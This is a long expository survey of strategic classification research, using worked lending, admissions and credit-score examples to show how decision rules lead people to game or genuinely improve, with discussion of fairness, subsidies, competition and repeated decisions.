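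The student cheats if the teacher grades only the test and copies if the teacher grades only the homework. Studying raises both scores at once, though cheating raises the test score faster and copying raises the homework score faster. If each counts for half, an hour of study adds 2 points to the final grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. As long as scores rise in proportion to effort, studying is the best choice whenever the test's weight is between one third and two thirds.

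No weights would get the student to study if an hour of study added only 1 point to each score. The student could get the same scores from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, and would have 20 minutes left to raise them further.

Kleinberg and Raghavan turn this into a general test. It compares one hour of the effort that the evaluator wants with the shortest mix of activities that would raise every feature at least as much. If that mix takes less than an hour, no rule that rewards higher features can bring about the wanted effort. Otherwise, some weighted sum of the features can. A similar test works when the evaluator wants a combination of activities. The right weights depend on how much time people have and how quickly the returns to effort diminish, but the result of the test doesn't depend on either.

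Designers should reward several features that real improvement raises together. A review site could rank restaurants by both ratings and visits, for example, because an owner can fake either one but better food raises both.

The test requires the evaluator to know how much each activity adds to each feature, which Miller and colleagues point out is itself causal knowledge. The test may also often come out negative. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) describes the negative case, where some gaming change is at least as cost-efficient as every improving one, as the more practical situation.

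### One score that can rise for two reasons

A lender that uses a single score has no weights to balance and can't sort its features into causal and non-causal ones. Xie and colleagues point out that a student can raise an exam score by cheating or by working hard, so whether a higher score is gaming or improvement depends on what the student did, not on the feature. A causal model can still represent this, with study affecting knowledge and cheating affecting the score directly, but the designer can't solve the problem by choosing which features to use.

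The designer can still move the cut-off. In the earlier example based on the model of Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, people less than 2 points below the cut-off gamed, and those between 2 and 34 points below it improved, which always made them qualified. Moving the cut-off doesn't change these ranges, only which people fall within them.

Applied to the lender's evenly spread applicants, this gives:

- **Cut-off of 60.** The 2 people per 100 who start between 58 and 60 game, and they are unqualified. The 32 who start between 26 and 58 improve.
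- **Cut-off of 62.** The people who game now start between 60 and 62 and are already qualified. Another 32 unqualified people improve.
- **Cut-off of 80.** Only 14 unqualified people improve, because the rest are too far away.

A small increase in the cut-off removes harmful gaming without reducing improvement, while a large one discourages most people who would have improved. If improvement takes 90% of the value of acceptance instead of 30%, people game if they are less than 14 points below the cut-off, and improve only if they are between 14 and 22 points below it. The lender would then have to raise the cut-off to 74 to stop unqualified people from gaming, and only 8 people would improve.

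Alhanouti and Naghizadeh distinguish three cases by how hard it is to improve. If improvement is easy enough, then among the people who respond, those furthest from the cut-off choose to improve. If it is moderately hard, some of them gamble on gaming instead. If it is very hard, nobody improves, wherever the cut-off is set. In that case, setting the cut-off in anticipation of gaming only shifts the gaming from unqualified people to qualified ones.

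Their proof that anticipating gaming leads to more improvement applies when improvement is within people's reach. One of its conditions is that the range of distances from the cut-off at which people improve must be wider than the spread of unqualified people's scores. Raising the cut-off then doesn't make the lowest scorers give up on improving, as it did for some people in the lender's example.

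Fairness rules can weaken the incentive to improve. They typically lower the cut-off for a disadvantaged group and raise it for an advantaged one. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh show that, for certain starting cut-offs, improvement then falls in the disadvantaged group and rises in the advantaged one. In their simulations with American credit scores, a lender who anticipated applicants' responses could equalise acceptance rates with a much smaller reduction in the disadvantaged group's cut-off than a lender who did not. The direction of this effect is plausible, but the simulations probably overstate how far effort can change a credit score, so the estimated sizes are unreliable.

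### When both sides gain

Góis and colleagues give conditions under which a rule that uses only causal features makes no mistakes. Suppose the lender decides by income, measured from 0 to 100. Nobody below 40 can repay and everybody above 60 can. Between 40 and 60, repayment depends on a person's background, which the lender can't see. If incomes were fixed, the lender could not avoid some mistakes.

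But suppose people can raise their incomes and are willing to climb up to 20 points for a loan. With a cut-off of 60, everyone in the uncertain range climbs to 60, where they can all repay. Everyone who stays below 60 started below 40 and couldn't have repaid. The lender makes no mistakes because it has given people a reason to leave the range where it couldn't judge them.

This rule also works if people are willing to climb further than expected. If they would climb 30 points instead of 20, those who start between 30 and 40 become good borrowers too. But the defence against gaming, a cut-off of 80, would let in 10 unqualified applicants per 100 if people were willing to climb 30 points.

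The result requires that background stop mattering beyond some level of the causal features, and that people find acceptance worth the effort of reaching it. Góis and colleagues acknowledge both as limitations. If background matters at every level, a rule based only on causal features loses the information education gives about background, but its average prediction loss stays within a fixed bound after people respond. A rule that also uses education and is trained on old records has no such bound, because people can change their education in ways that break its link with repayment. In simulations, a rule that used both kinds of feature did poorly when people responded more strongly than the designer had planned for.

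A lender who makes fewer mistakes doesn't necessarily make applicants better off. Góis and colleagues compare an institution that ignores responses with one that anticipates them. They give applicants the value of acceptance γ, minus their effort, minus a further loss L if they were accepted but are unqualified, as when a borrower defaults. If L is ignored, applicants as a whole lose when the institution starts to anticipate them, because it accepts fewer people. Once L is counted, they gain only if

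L > (E + γR) / (I + W).

E is the total extra effort, R is the number of people who lose their acceptance, I is the number who switch from gaming to improvement, and W is the number of unqualified people the institution no longer accepts.

For example, suppose 20 in every 100 people each spend 10 units of effort on gaming a rule and get loans worth 20 that they can't repay. Under a new rule based on causal features, 15 of them improve instead, at 15 units each, and the other 5 give up. The 15 who improve spend 75 units more in total and the other 5 save 50, so E is 25. Applicants gain on average if L is above (25 + 20 × 5) / (15 + 5), or 6.25, which means a borrower's loss from a default has to be at least about a third of what the loan is worth.

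In the original example, where nobody can improve, moving the cut-off from 60 to 80 helps applicants only if a default costs them more than 20, the full value of the loan. When applicants can improve, it is much easier for both sides to gain.

The condition is about averages, so some people can still lose. With L at 8, each of the 15 people who improve gains 3 units, but each of the 5 who give up loses 2. The model also assumes that people ignore L when they decide how to respond. Someone who expected a default to be this costly might not have gamed the first rule.

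Góis and colleagues simulate the responses in their experiments, some of which use real data for the features. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), which also studies features that can change outcomes, says that the research is still far from applicable in real social settings.

### If the designer can't tell how much people will improve

*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* compares two simpler rules for designers who can't run experiments to find out whether a response is gaming or improvement. The naive rule would be most accurate if nobody responded, and the gaming-proof rule would be most accurate if every response were gaming. The paper proves that when people's responses improve their chances of being qualified, the gaming-proof rule is at least as accurate as the naive one.

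To see why, suppose the chance of repaying rises steadily from 30% at a score of 40 to 50% at 60 and 70% at 80. People who raise their score get the chance of repaying that goes with the new score. The naive cut-off is 60, where repayment becomes more likely than default, and the gaming-proof cut-off is 80. The two rules differ only for people who start between 40 and 80:

| Starting score | Mistakes at a cut-off of 60 | Mistakes at a cut-off of 80 |
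|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | 10 (all climb to 60, and half default) | 8 (all refused, but 40% would have repaid) |
| 60 to 80 | 8 (nobody climbs, and 40% default) | 6 (all climb to 80, and 30% default) |

The naive rule draws people to the score at which the lender is least sure whether they will repay. The gaming-proof rule leaves those people's scores unchanged and draws others to a score at which most will repay. The paper also proves that, for a single score, the most accurate cut-off lies between the naive and gaming-proof cut-offs, inclusive.

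This doesn't contradict the example with real study, in which a cut-off of 60 was better. Both cut-offs were perfectly accurate there, and the theorem allows a tie. It says nothing about how many people become qualified, and on that measure the paper's experiments favour the naive rule:

| Dataset | Error: naive | Error: gaming-proof | Error: improvement-aware | Improved: naive | Improved: gaming-proof | Improved: improvement-aware |
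|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 62.4% | 15.5% | 15.8% | 153 | 128 | 104 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 38.9% | 32.5% | 22.0% | 35 | 17 | 47 |
| Law School | 5.3% | 30.1% | 4.7% | 31 | 9 | 41 |
| ACS Income | 40.6% | 19.5% | 6.4% | 1,330 | 725 | 2,310 |
| Artificial data | 36.6% | 21.1% | 6.3% | 148 | 35 | 192 |

In every dataset, fewer people improved under the gaming-proof rule than under the naive rule. The gaming-proof rule was more accurate on four of the five datasets, but much less accurate on the law school dataset. The theorem compares ideal versions of the two rules, so a trained version can do worse. The improvement-aware rule, which the paper proposes, is trained using an estimate of how responses will change people's qualifications. In four datasets, it was the most accurate rule and led the most people to improve.

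These figures depend on the strong assumption that people who reach new features are as likely to be qualified as the people who already had them. The paper presents this as a way to avoid dividing features into causal and non-causal ones. But Miller and colleagues say that similar models make the strongest possible causal assumption, because every feature then determines the qualification. In the software example, applicants who write more open-source code would have to become as skilled as those who were already writing that much. If the assumption is false, some of the people counted as improved were only gaming.

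### Training for several parties at once

Since accuracy gives no credit for making someone qualified, a designer who values improvement has to add it to the objective. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning*, do this by training a rule to minimise

institution's loss + λ₁ · society's loss + λ₂ · applicants' loss.

The institution's loss measures how badly the rule predicts qualifications before anyone responds. Society's loss falls as people become more qualified and includes an extra penalty for anyone who becomes less qualified. The applicants' loss counts the people whose qualifications the rule underestimates. The designer chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

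The three aims can conflict even when the rule is perfectly accurate. In one of Xie and Zhang's examples, an employer wants moderate skill because overqualified people also fit the job badly. Fit is 4x(1 − x), where x is skill from 0 to 1, and the employer uses exactly this formula as its score. An applicant with a skill of 0.4 has a fit of 0.96 and knows only that the score rises with skill at that point, at a rate of 0.8. If the effort of changing skill is the square of the change, the applicant moves to 0.8, which lowers their fit to 0.64.

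Xie and Zhang prove that all three aims can be fully met for every population and all costs only if the designer can use the true formula as the rule and people know enough about it to reconstruct it. Otherwise the designer may have to trade one aim against another. In tests on German credit data, giving more weight to society slightly worsened the results for the other two parties, while giving more weight to applicants clearly reduced accuracy. On Californian income data, giving more weight to society harmed only the applicants. The responses were again simulated.

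The applicants' loss is a narrow measure of their interests. It leaves out effort because, Xie and Zhang argue, effort isn't necessarily a burden when people can improve. It also doesn't count the refusal of an applicant who really is unqualified, although that applicant may still have wanted the loan.

A more basic objection is that the designer decides what counts as improvement. Xie and Zhang measure it with a model that the designer trains on past records, and assume that when people's features change, their qualifications will still match the model's predictions. If the model mistakes a non-causal feature for a causal one, training will reward gaming and count it as a benefit to society.

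A better causal model would correct that error, but it wouldn't settle which changes are desirable. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who can lower the risk of heart disease with a better diet or with statins, which reduce cholesterol. Neither is gaming, because both lower the risk. A doctor may still prefer the diet, and in the paper's model the designer's preference decides which kind of effort is desirable. A patient with little time to cook might prefer statins.

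Miller and colleagues acknowledge that "good" and "bad" responses usually mean good and bad for whoever runs the system. They also cite an argument that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling how a rule treats them, even when their response counts as gaming.

A designer could fairly answer that leaving improvement out of the objective is also a choice, since it sets λ₁ to zero, and that explicit weights at least give people something to dispute. But stating the weights doesn't help with harms that none of the three losses measures. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's argument about child-welfare tools that count a family's past use of public services as a sign of risk. Parents may give up food stamps or public housing to avoid a high risk score. If the designer's model treats less use of services as lower risk, this would count as an improvement during training, even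 if the children had less to eat.

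## Assuming equal costs and no effect of one person on another

The lender's cut-off of 80 works only if every applicant is willing to raise their score by 20 points to get a loan. Some people have less time or money to spend on their scores. Suppose half of the applicants belong to group A, whose members need one unit of effort to gain a point, and half to group B, whose members need two. Scores in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 100, everyone who starts at 60 or above is qualified, and a loan is worth 20 units of effort to everyone. Members of group B will then raise their scores by at most 10 points.

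A cut-off of 80 still sorts group A perfectly. In group B, qualified people who start between 60 and 70 would have to gain more than 10 points, so they give up. The lender refuses a quarter of the qualified people in group B (10 of the 40 in every 100 members) and none in group A.

### Opposite errors in the two groups

A cut-off of 70 would sort group B perfectly but approve 10 unqualified people per 100 from group A. Between 70 and 80, each point added to the cut-off prevents one bad loan in group A but means one qualified person in group B is refused.

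*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that this pattern is general. Each group has a cut-off that would sort it perfectly, here 80 for group A and 70 for group B. A cut-off below both adds bad loans without preventing any wrongful refusals, and a cut-off above both does the reverse. A lender that wants few errors therefore chooses a cut-off between the two, however it weighs the two kinds of error. All its bad loans then go to group A, and all its wrongful refusals fall on group B. The same holds for rules that combine several features, as long as costs are linear.

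The lender in this result knows both groups' costs exactly but makes errors because it has to use one rule for everyone. A lender who wrongly believes everyone's costs are like group A's will choose 80, and all the errors will affect group B.

Knowing the costs may not change that choice. In the example, every cut-off from 70 to 80 produces the same number of errors if the two groups are of equal size. If group B makes up only a fifth of the applicants, raising the cut-off by a point within that range prevents four bad loans for every wrongful refusal it causes, so 80 is the most accurate cut-off. Hu and colleagues show that the most accurate cut-off also depends on how costs change along the scale. With evenly spread scores and groups of equal size, it is the one that suits group A if each extra point costs more higher up the scale, and the one that suits group B if each extra point costs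 less.

Only the cost relative to the benefit matters, so the same errors arise if a loan is worth half as much to members of group B, or if the same sum is harder for them to spare.

### The burden on qualified people

Qualified members of group B also need more effort to be accepted. At a cut-off of 80, the social burden is 5 units in group A and 10 in group B, so the social gap is 5. At a cut-off of 70, the burdens are 1.25 and 2.5, so the gap is 1.25. Milli and colleagues prove that if qualified people in both groups have the same features, and every change takes group B κ times as much effort, the gap is κ − 1 times group A's burden. A higher cut-off therefore increases both that burden and the gap.

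A gap can arise even when costs are equal, because qualified people in one group may look less qualified than those in another. Milli and colleagues give the example of an employer who counts grammatical errors in job applications. Careless applicants make more errors, but so do careful applicants who are not native speakers. Under a mild condition on costs, raising the cut-off widens this gap too.

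Milli and colleagues found this second kind of disadvantage in 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. If raising a score by a point is equally hard for everyone, a higher cut-off therefore adds more to the burden on creditworthy Black borrowers than on creditworthy white borrowers. When Milli and colleagues assumed instead that gaining a point is harder for Black borrowers, this gap in burden grew faster as the cut-off rose. They suggest the wage gap as one reason it might be harder, since paying off debt is easier on a higher income.

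The data contain the difference in scores but not the costs, so the direction of the gap is much better supported than its size. The result also depends on using burden as the measure. If the measure were instead what qualified people gain from the rule after subtracting their effort, the gap would not always grow with the cut-off, because at a high enough cut-off members of both groups give up and gain nothing.

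Some evidence from universities suggests that equal rules can have unequal effects when costs differ. Many universities let both men and women pause the "tenure clock", the time they have to earn a permanent post, for a year after a child is born. Milli and colleagues cite a study in which this policy widened the gap between men's and women's tenure rates. The suggested reason is that women did more of the childcare, so men had more time for research that year.

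### How a subsidy can backfire

Hu and colleagues show that helping group B with its costs can leave no applicant better off and some worse off, because the lender may respond by raising the cut-off.

Suppose the lender minds wrongful refusals more than bad loans, so it starts with a cut-off of 70. It then offers to cover three eighths of group B's effort, which reduces the cost of a point from 2 units to 1.25. Members of group B are now willing to climb 16 points. The lender can raise its cut-off to 76 without losing any qualified applicants, and its bad loans in group A fall from 10 per 100 to 4. But qualified people in group B now have to work harder:

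| Starting score in group B | Effort before the subsidy (cut-off 70) | Effort after the subsidy (cut-off 76) |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 16 | 17.5 |
| 66 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 70 | 0 | 7.5 |

Group A loses too, since its members face the higher cut-off without any help. Only the lender gains, provided the subsidy is cheap enough.

In the main example that Hu and colleagues give, some qualified people even lose their acceptance. Put on a scale from 0 to 100, people in group A are qualified from 40 upwards and people in group B from 30 upwards. The steps are:

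1. Without a subsidy, a cut-off of 39.8 sorts group B perfectly but wrongly accepts 12.8% of group A. A cut-off of 54.6 would sort group A perfectly but wrongly refuse 13.0% of group B. The lender narrowly prefers the lower one.
2. The lender offers to pay 44% of group B's costs. With this help, a cut-off of 54.6 would wrongly refuse only 4.8% of group B.
3. The higher cut-off now causes fewer errors, so the lender adopts it.
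4. Qualified people in group B who start between 30 and 34.8 are refused, although they would have got in without the subsidy. Someone who starts at 35 still gets in, but at a cost of 99% of what acceptance is worth instead of 47%.

The two cut-offs were almost equally good for the lender before the subsidy, so it was easy to make the lender switch from one to the other. In another example, with linear costs and a lender who gives wrongful refusals twice the weight of bad loans, the best subsidy covers just 0.6% of costs and the cut-off barely moves. These examples prove that a subsidy can do harm, but not that it usually does.

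Hu and colleagues note that a lender can avoid the paradox by classifying people as it did before the subsidy. But if the lender in the first example keeps its cut-off at 70, unqualified people in group B who start between 54 and 60 can now reach it, which adds 6 bad loans per 100. A lender interested only in its own errors would have no reason to offer a subsidy on those terms, so the promise of one would probably have to come from a regulator or a funder.

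Using features that nobody can change may be a better remedy than a subsidy. Hu and colleagues construct a case in which the lender and both groups do better when gaming is impossible than when people can game, with or without a subsidy.

### Whether fairness rules repair the harm

The lender could instead adopt a fairness rule such as equal opportunity, meaning equal acceptance rates for qualified people. The table compares three policies (errors per 100 people in each group):

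| Policy | Qualified people refused (A, B) | Unqualified people accepted (A, B) | Social burden (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 for everyone | 0, 10 | 0, 0 | 5, 10 |
| 70 for everyone | 0, 0 | 10, 0 | 1.25, 2.5 |
| 80 for A, 70 for B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 2.5 |

A single cut-off of 70 satisfies equal opportunity, but the burden on group B is still twice that on group A. Separate cut-offs remove every error, so they satisfy any fairness measure based on errors. They also reverse the difference in burden, because qualified people in group A now have to reach a higher score. A fairness rule that does not account for effort can prevent wrongful refusals and still leave one group working much harder than the other. Separate cut-offs may be illegal, as they are for race in American lending.

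Both groups in this example have the same qualification rate. When the rates differ, two common fairness measures conflict. Error-rate balance requires that a qualified person has the same chance of acceptance in either group, and that an unqualified person's chance doesn't depend on their group either. Predictive parity requires that accepted people are equally likely to be qualified in both groups.

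Suppose a lender accepts 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in each group. Of the people it accepts, 80% will repay in a group where half are qualified, but only 50% will in a group where a fifth are qualified. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and separately Chouldechova, proved that when qualification rates differ, no classifier can give groups both equal error rates and equal repayment rates among those accepted, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

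Those proofs take the qualification rates as given. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, people choose whether to become qualified, and the rule affects their choice. Let T be the chance of acceptance for a qualified person, F the chance for an unqualified one, and r the value of acceptance, which the paper calls the stakes. A person becomes qualified if the cost of doing so is at most

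r(T − F).

In the paper's method, the institution first equalises T and F across the groups by adding some randomness to its decisions. It then sets different stakes for each group so that the same share of each becomes qualified. Equal error rates and equal qualification rates together guarantee predictive parity.

For example, let T be 0.8 and F be 0.2. Suppose the costs of becoming qualified follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, centred on 0 in one group and on 1 in the other. If acceptance is worth 2 to everyone, 88% of the low-cost group becomes qualified but only 58% of the high-cost group. To bring the high-cost group up to 88%, the institution has to make acceptance worth about 3.67 to that group, which a lender might do by offering them a lower interest rate. The two fairness measures are then compatible, but acceptance is worth more to the high-cost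 group than to the low-cost group.

If costs vary more in one group than in the other, there can be a level of equal stakes at which both groups reach the same qualification rate. In one of the paper's examples, that rate is 84%. In another, the rates are equal only at 16%, which the institution can reach only by penalising people for being qualified.

This result doesn't help a lender whose applicants can only game the classifier. According to the paper, gaming doesn't change qualification rates, so the conflict remains whenever those rates differ between groups. Where people can become qualified, the institution still needs to know how costs are distributed in each group, which it can seldom observe. The paper presents its method as proof that a solution exists, not as a recommendation.

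### When places are limited

The lender can give a loan to everyone who reaches its cut-off, but when a college has a fixed number of places, admitting one applicant means refusing another.

Suppose 100 applicants with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 compete for 20 places, and the college takes the highest scores. Raising a score by one point takes one unit of effort, and a place is worth 20 units. If nobody makes an effort, everyone above 80 gets in. If only one applicant, at 75, adds 10 points, that applicant displaces someone. But if everyone adds 10 points, the score needed rises to 90 and the same 20 people get in. Together the applicants have used 1,000 units of effort on places worth 400. Yet an applicant who started at 82 could not safely have skipped the effort, because a score of 82 would no longer get them in.

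In *Strategic ranking*, Liu, Garg and Borgs (2021) prove that competition preserves the original ranking in a more general model, where applicants differ in skill but have the same costs of effort. If a score is worth reaching for one applicant, it is also worth reaching for anyone more skilled, who can reach it with less effort. So nobody can get a better chance of a place by overtaking a more skilled rival.

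Applicants in this model add different amounts of effort, because those with no chance don't try. In the example, any cut-off below 100 would attract more than 20 people, so competition pushes it up to 100. The 20 people who start above 80 then raise their scores by 10 points on average, and everyone else makes no effort. The successful applicants spend 200 units in total, half of what their places are worth, to get places they would have had if nobody had tried.

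Unlike the lender, the college can choose the right people without predicting any of this. It takes the top 20, so a wrong response model doesn't make it less accurate. Whether the applicants' effort is wasted depends on what they learn while preparing. Liu and colleagues assume that higher scores have value for the school and for society, as they would if applicants learned something useful. If applicants only learn tricks for the test, nobody benefits from the effort.

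### Limited places and unequal costs together

Sahoo and Wager (2022), in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, object that assuming everyone is equally able to raise their score is a very strong assumption. Richer students, for instance, can pay for tutoring. When people differ in this ability, competition no longer preserves their ranking.

Suppose 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B compete for 40 places. The cut-off settles at 95, where 25 people from group A and 15 from group B find the effort worthwhile. If nobody had made an effort, each group would have had 20 places. Five people from group B who started between 80 and 85 therefore lose their places to people from group A who started between 75 and 80.

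Sahoo and Wager look for the weights on test scores and grades that give a college the best results once the cut-off has settled. A trial of new weights on a few applicants would not show how the cut-off changes when the weights apply to everyone. Their method makes tiny random changes to the weights and the cut-off applied to each applicant, and uses the results to estimate both the direct effect of changing the weights and the effect through competition. They tested it in simulations, including one that used data from an American study of students that began in 1988.

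The mathematics scores of students admitted to leading American colleges rose steadily between 1986 and 2003, which Sahoo and Wager cite as a sign of growing competition. The rise fits the model, but scores would also rise if students were learning more or if more good students applied.

A lottery can reduce the pressure. If the college in the 20-place example draws its 20 students at random from the top 40 applicants, reaching the top 40 gives an applicant a 50% chance of a place, which is worth 10 units. The cut-off for the draw settles at 70, and total effort falls from 200 units to 50. The drawback is that, on average, half of the places go to people who started outside the top 20.

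Liu and colleagues prove that applicants as a whole do best under a pure lottery, because nobody then makes any effort. Among policies that give everyone above one cut-off the same chance of admission, the school does best with no randomness. But with more than two levels of chance, some randomness can benefit the school too, because it can make the strongest applicants compete harder.

Lotteries can also help a disadvantaged group. Liu and colleagues model disadvantage as a lower return on effort, so that a student at a poorly funded school gets a lower score for the same skill and work. More randomness narrows the welfare gap between equally skilled people in the two groups, provided they are skilled enough to get into the draw from either group. For many distributions of skill, it also gives the disadvantaged group more places. In the 40-place example, group B can expect about 19 places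 instead of 15 if the college draws at random from the top 80. These results are theoretical and leave out any value that applicants get from effort itself.

### When one person's gaming makes it harder for others

People can affect one another even when places are unlimited. Economists call such effects externalities. Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, return to the parents who buy books to impress an admissions office. If every parent does this, books become more expensive. If many applicants from one school claim to be top of their class, the college may start checking their claims.

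Hossain and colleagues subtract a term for these effects from each person's benefit, in addition to the usual cost. They give two versions:

- **Risk of detection.** The harm to each person grows with both their own gaming and other people's. Honest applicants lose nothing.
- **Congestion.** The harm grows as people's features become more alike, so honest people suffer too. For example, some countries favour immigrants who promise to settle in thinly populated areas. If many applicants move there just to qualify, housing becomes more expensive for everyone who arrives.

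When people affect one another, each person's best response depends on everyone else's, so the designer has to find a set of responses in which nobody would want to change their own. Hossain and colleagues prove that exactly one such set exists under certain conditions, including that any two people affect each other equally. When these conditions hold, the designer can compute that set and train a classifier against it.

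In the single-group lender example, suppose that each point takes an extra tenth of a unit of effort for every person per 100 who games. With a cut-off of 80, only those who start above 70 will climb. They make up 10 of every 100 people, so each point takes them 2 units of effort, and the person at 70 uses the full 20. The lender refuses 10 qualified people per 100 because it expected more gaming than took place. A cut-off of 70 would have sorted everyone correctly.

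Hossain and colleagues found signs of the same over-defence in simulations on artificial data. A classifier trained without externalities did worse than one trained with them, especially when costs and externalities were both high. They suggest it was trained to counter more extreme gaming than occurred. Their model requires the designer to know how strongly people affect one another, and they leave measuring this with real people to future work.

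### Applicants who use the same AI tools

A ranking stays the same if everyone's score rises by the same amount, but it changes if a tool helps weak applicants much more than strong ones. Language models may have this effect on written applications. A carefully tailored cover letter used to take time, so employers could learn something from it about the person who wrote it.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies what happened when Freelancer.com, a large online freelance marketplace, gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Workers with access to the tool sent letters that matched the job posts more closely. After it arrived, the correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer called back fell by 52%. The fall was immediate and was larger among experienced employers. Tailoring became more common but less useful for getting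 a callback, as the ranking model would predict for effort that everyone can add.

The weaker correlation is an observed change in how employers chose, but it doesn't show who gained or lost work. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) estimates that with data from the same marketplace. Before language models, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent customised applications, and afterwards they were not. Galdin and Silbert then used a model of the market to simulate hiring if written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

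Those percentages describe a simulated market in which letters have lost all their value as evidence. In the data that Cui and colleagues studied, tailoring was still somewhat connected with callbacks, so the tool's real effect may have been smaller. But this harm has the opposite cause from the harm of unequal costs. The employer misses qualified applicants when the effort is too much for some of them, and also when a tool removes almost all the effort for everyone, because their applications then look like everyone else's.

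Employers responded by relying more on workers' histories, which a chatbot can't improve. That may restore some of the lost information, but it probably makes it harder for capable newcomers, who have no history, to get their first job.

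## Assuming that people respond once, to today's rule

The lender's cut-off of 80 also depends on the assumption that applicants respond only once and compare their effort with the value of a single loan. But many people face a rule repeatedly, like a shopkeeper who renews a credit line every year, and the institution may change the rule in between.

Suppose a change of features takes 30 units of effort, acceptance is worth 20 units a year, and people value next year's acceptance 0.9 times as much as this year's. A short-sighted person, who weighs only the next decision, does nothing. A far-sighted person also weighs later decisions. If the change lasts two years, it brings them 20 + 18 = 38 units, so they make it. (Papers call the two kinds of people myopic and non-myopic.)

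If raised scores last two years in the lender's example, far-sighted applicants will raise their scores by up to 38 points instead of 20. With a cut-off of 80, the lender then lends to 18 unqualified people per 100, those who start between 42 and 60. A cut-off of 98 would exclude them. But if applicants turn out to be short-sighted, the lender using that cut-off refuses 18 qualified people per 100, those who start between 60 and 78.

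Far-sighted people also have to guess what the lender will do. Someone with a score of 50 who expects the cut-off to rise to 98 next year won't climb 30 points for a single year's loan.

People who look ahead may choose to improve rather than game the classifier. Suppose the 30 units go towards real study, whose benefit lasts two years, while gaming takes 18 units and has to be repeated every year. A short-sighted person games the classifier, for a net gain of 2. Over two years, gaming brings a net gain of 2 + 1.8 = 3.8 and studying brings 8, so a far-sighted person studies.

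### A series of decisions

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, for a single decision, no rule that rewards higher features will get people to improve if gaming raises every feature with less effort. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* examines whether a series of decisions can get people to improve in that case.

In its model, people start at the lowest of several levels, and each level brings a higher reward than the one below. At every step, a classifier estimates the chance η that a person meets the standard for their level, and then promotes them, demotes them or leaves them where they are. The probability of staying is 4η(1 − η), so people with η near 0.5 rarely move. Someone with η = 0.9 has a 58% chance of promotion, a 6% chance of demotion and a 36% chance of staying.

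Gaming raises a person's feature for one step only. Improvement raises the feature by the same amount and also adds to the person's skill, which fades by a fixed share each step. In the main simulations, that share is a tenth, a unit of gaming costs 0.75, and a unit of improvement costs 0.80.

The paper defines two policies. A greedy person maximises the expected reward from the next decision minus the effort. Since gaming raises the feature as much as building skill does and takes less effort, a greedy person only ever games. A far-sighted person maximises total future reward minus effort, with later steps counting for less, so they have a reason to care that skill lasts. Keeping a feature at 3 through skill means replacing 0.3 units per step, an effort of 0.24, while someone with no skill has to game all 3 units every step, an effort of 2.25.

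The designer can use this difference by keeping the steps between levels small. Someone with no skill must be able to reach the first level, and each standard must be higher than the last. The steps must also be small enough that people whose skills have faded a little still find it worthwhile to improve again, whether the last decision moved them up, down or not at all.

The proofs compare someone who never games with someone who never improves, both of whom look only one step ahead. Under this design, the person who never games spends most of their time at or near the top level. The other person's skill fades to nothing, and they stay around the highest level that someone without skill finds worth gaming for. Never gaming also brings the higher average payoff if the steps are small enough. The condition for this fails if gaming costs much less than improvement or the reward per level is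 very large. The main simulations don't cover the first case, because improvement costs only about 7% more than gaming in them.

The number of levels the designer needs depends on how readily the classifier declines to decide. With the top standard held fixed, people did better by never gaming once there were at least three levels under two versions of the classifier, and at least seven under a third. But people who improved less than about 30% of the time could do worse than people who only gamed. When they improved less than a tenth of the time, the classifier also became less accurate, because a little real skill let them reach more levels at which they could cheat.

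These proofs show which habit leaves people better off, not what a far-sighted person would do, and the paper calls this a major limitation. It does approximate the far-sighted policy by simulation, using a learning algorithm that could mix gaming and improvement. With many small steps, the resulting policy put more effort into improvement than into gaming, even though improvement was harder. However, the institution's results generally got worse as the number of levels grew, because the classifier's judgements of whether people met the next standard were less certain. A designer who wants honest effort may therefore have to accept fewer correct decisions at each step.

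### Effort that pays off slowly

In the examples so far, effort works at once and its benefits may last. But the benefits often take time to arrive, as when a borrower pays every bill on time and their credit score rises months later. Xie, Tan and Zhang (2024) model this delay in *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement*.

Let x, between 0 and 1, measure how closely a person's skills match what the institution wants. The person chooses an effort k between 0 and 1 at the start, and the match then improves in every round t according to

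1/x_t² − 1 = (1/x₀² − 1) / (1 + k)^(2t).

More effort makes progress faster, and people who start with a better match need less time to reach any given standard. If H is the number of rounds until x reaches the cut-off, the person's payoff is

1/(1 + r)^H − k,

where r measures how quickly a delayed acceptance loses value.

Suppose a person starts at 0.5 and faces a cut-off of 0.8. With r = 0.1, acceptance loses about 9% of its value per round. The best effort is then about 0.23, which gets the person accepted after about four rounds with a payoff of 0.45. With r = 0.5, acceptance loses a third of its value per round, and no effort is worth making, because slow effort brings acceptance too late and the burden of faster effort outweighs the benefit.

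Xie and colleagues prove that such a dividing line always exists. At a cut-off of 0.8, everyone who starts above about 0.05 makes an effort when r is 0.1. When r is 0.5, only those above 0.52 do, and when r is 1, only those above 0.65. A designer who assumes that effort works immediately will expect a response from many people who have good reason to give up. Even a patient person can have a high r, because students have a fixed time before the application deadline and a borrower may need the money now.

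Lowering the cut-off brings some of these people back, but each of them then has less distance to cover. The cut-off that gives the largest total improvement falls as r rises. If starting matches are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the formula gives a best cut-off of about 0.94 when r is 0.1 and 0.72 when r is 0.5.

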